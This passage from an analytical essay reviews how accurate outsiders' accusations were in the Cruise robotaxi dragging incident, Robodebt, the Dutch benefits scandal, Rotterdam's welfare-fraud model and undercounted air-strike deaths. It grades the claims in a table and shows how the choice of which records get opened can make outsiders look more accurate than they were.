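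A Cruise robotaxi hit a woman, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Before they knew about the dragging, Cruise's press staff had drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman. At 3.45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again, and by the morning more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging. That afternoon, staff were still giving reporters the false statement, along with a video that ended at the impact, before the dragging.

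On 6 October, Forbes reported a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. The claim was correct, and outsiders might have worked it out from video alone. A Cruise engineer had pointed out that anyone with footage from before the impact could compare it with a social media video showing where the car ended up.

Cruise had met California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, on 3 October without mentioning the dragging. Employees said they played the full 45-second video over a poor internet connection. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Even with Cruise's internal messages, Quinn Emanuel could not be certain which video the company had shown, but thought it was probably the full one.

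The law firm also concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (Claims Journal, 2024). The US Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the offence as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

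Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise's owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report did not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm also did not interview the regulators. An investigation that an operator commissions can be excellent evidence of who knew what and when, but its conclusions about the operator's motives deserve less weight.

### What the accurate claims had in common

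The table lists grades for the claims outsiders made before they had the records. The last column gives the time to the first substantial confirmation or, for Rotterdam, the time it took to obtain the material.

| Case | Harm | Involvement | Contribution | Pattern | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes | Right | AI not at issue | AI not at issue | Right that the military undercounted deaths | 3 years 8 months for Zerai |
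| Robodebt | Right | Right | Right | Right | About 3 years |
| Dutch benefits | Right | Right, except on second nationality | Unproven for the model, staff searches missed | Right | 2 years |
| Rotterdam | Investigations and lost benefits right, wrongful ones uncounted | Right | Right that high scores led to investigations | Right for scores in the training data | Nearly 2 years |
| Cruise | Right, though first reports missed the dragging | Right | Wrong about the first collision, right about the dragging | No claim tested | 18 days after the Forbes report |

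Outsiders were most accurate about things they had seen themselves or could recalculate. Survivors could name the dead, and welfare recipients could check the arithmetic. Outsiders made more mistakes about things they could not see, such as which data went into the Dutch model. They also had little evidence of what officials or employees knew, which was what the records revealed most about.

The operators' early statements were often unreliable, for different reasons. Cruise's false statement began as an honest mistake, but within hours staff who knew it was false were still using it. An outsider who hears a denial should therefore ask again later, and ask what the operator has checked since.

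Confirmation came fastest in the Cruise case, where a regulator could suspend the company's permit and a second agency had received the full video within hours of meeting with Cruise. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* also benefited from a second copy of the evidence. Accountability can take much longer than confirmation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) reported on the conduct of six people involved in Robodebt more than nine years after the public criticism began.

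### Why these cases flatter outsiders

Courts, regulators and governments are more likely to open records when suspicion is already strong. Suppose outsiders make 1,000 accusations, 300 of them true. If records are opened for 10 per cent of the true accusations and 2 per cent of the false ones, 30 true accusations and 14 false ones get tested. Outsiders would appear to be right 68 per cent of the time, although only 30 per cent of their accusations were true.

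False accusations can also go uncounted when they are corrected quickly. If the Cruise taxi had stayed where it first stopped, the company's video would have disproved the accusation within a day, and few people would remember the mistaken headlines.

Rotterdam itself gave access to its records. Lighthouse Reports (2023) describes more than 100 requests for information in a dozen countries and says it chose Rotterdam because of that access, not because the city's system was especially novel. A city willing to hand over its model may have had less to hide than those that refused, so Rotterdam's model may not be representative of theirs.

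The Pentagon files come closest to a fair test, because the newspaper obtained dismissed allegations as well as accepted ones. The military accepted 216 of the 1,311 allegations, or 16 per cent. It rejected more than half of the others because it could find no matching strike, or too many possible matches, and its strike logs were often incomplete. If all 216 accepted allegations were true, the share of all allegations that were true could be anywhere from 16 to 100 per cent. Investigators could narrow that range by visiting the sites of a random sample of the 1,095 rejected cases.
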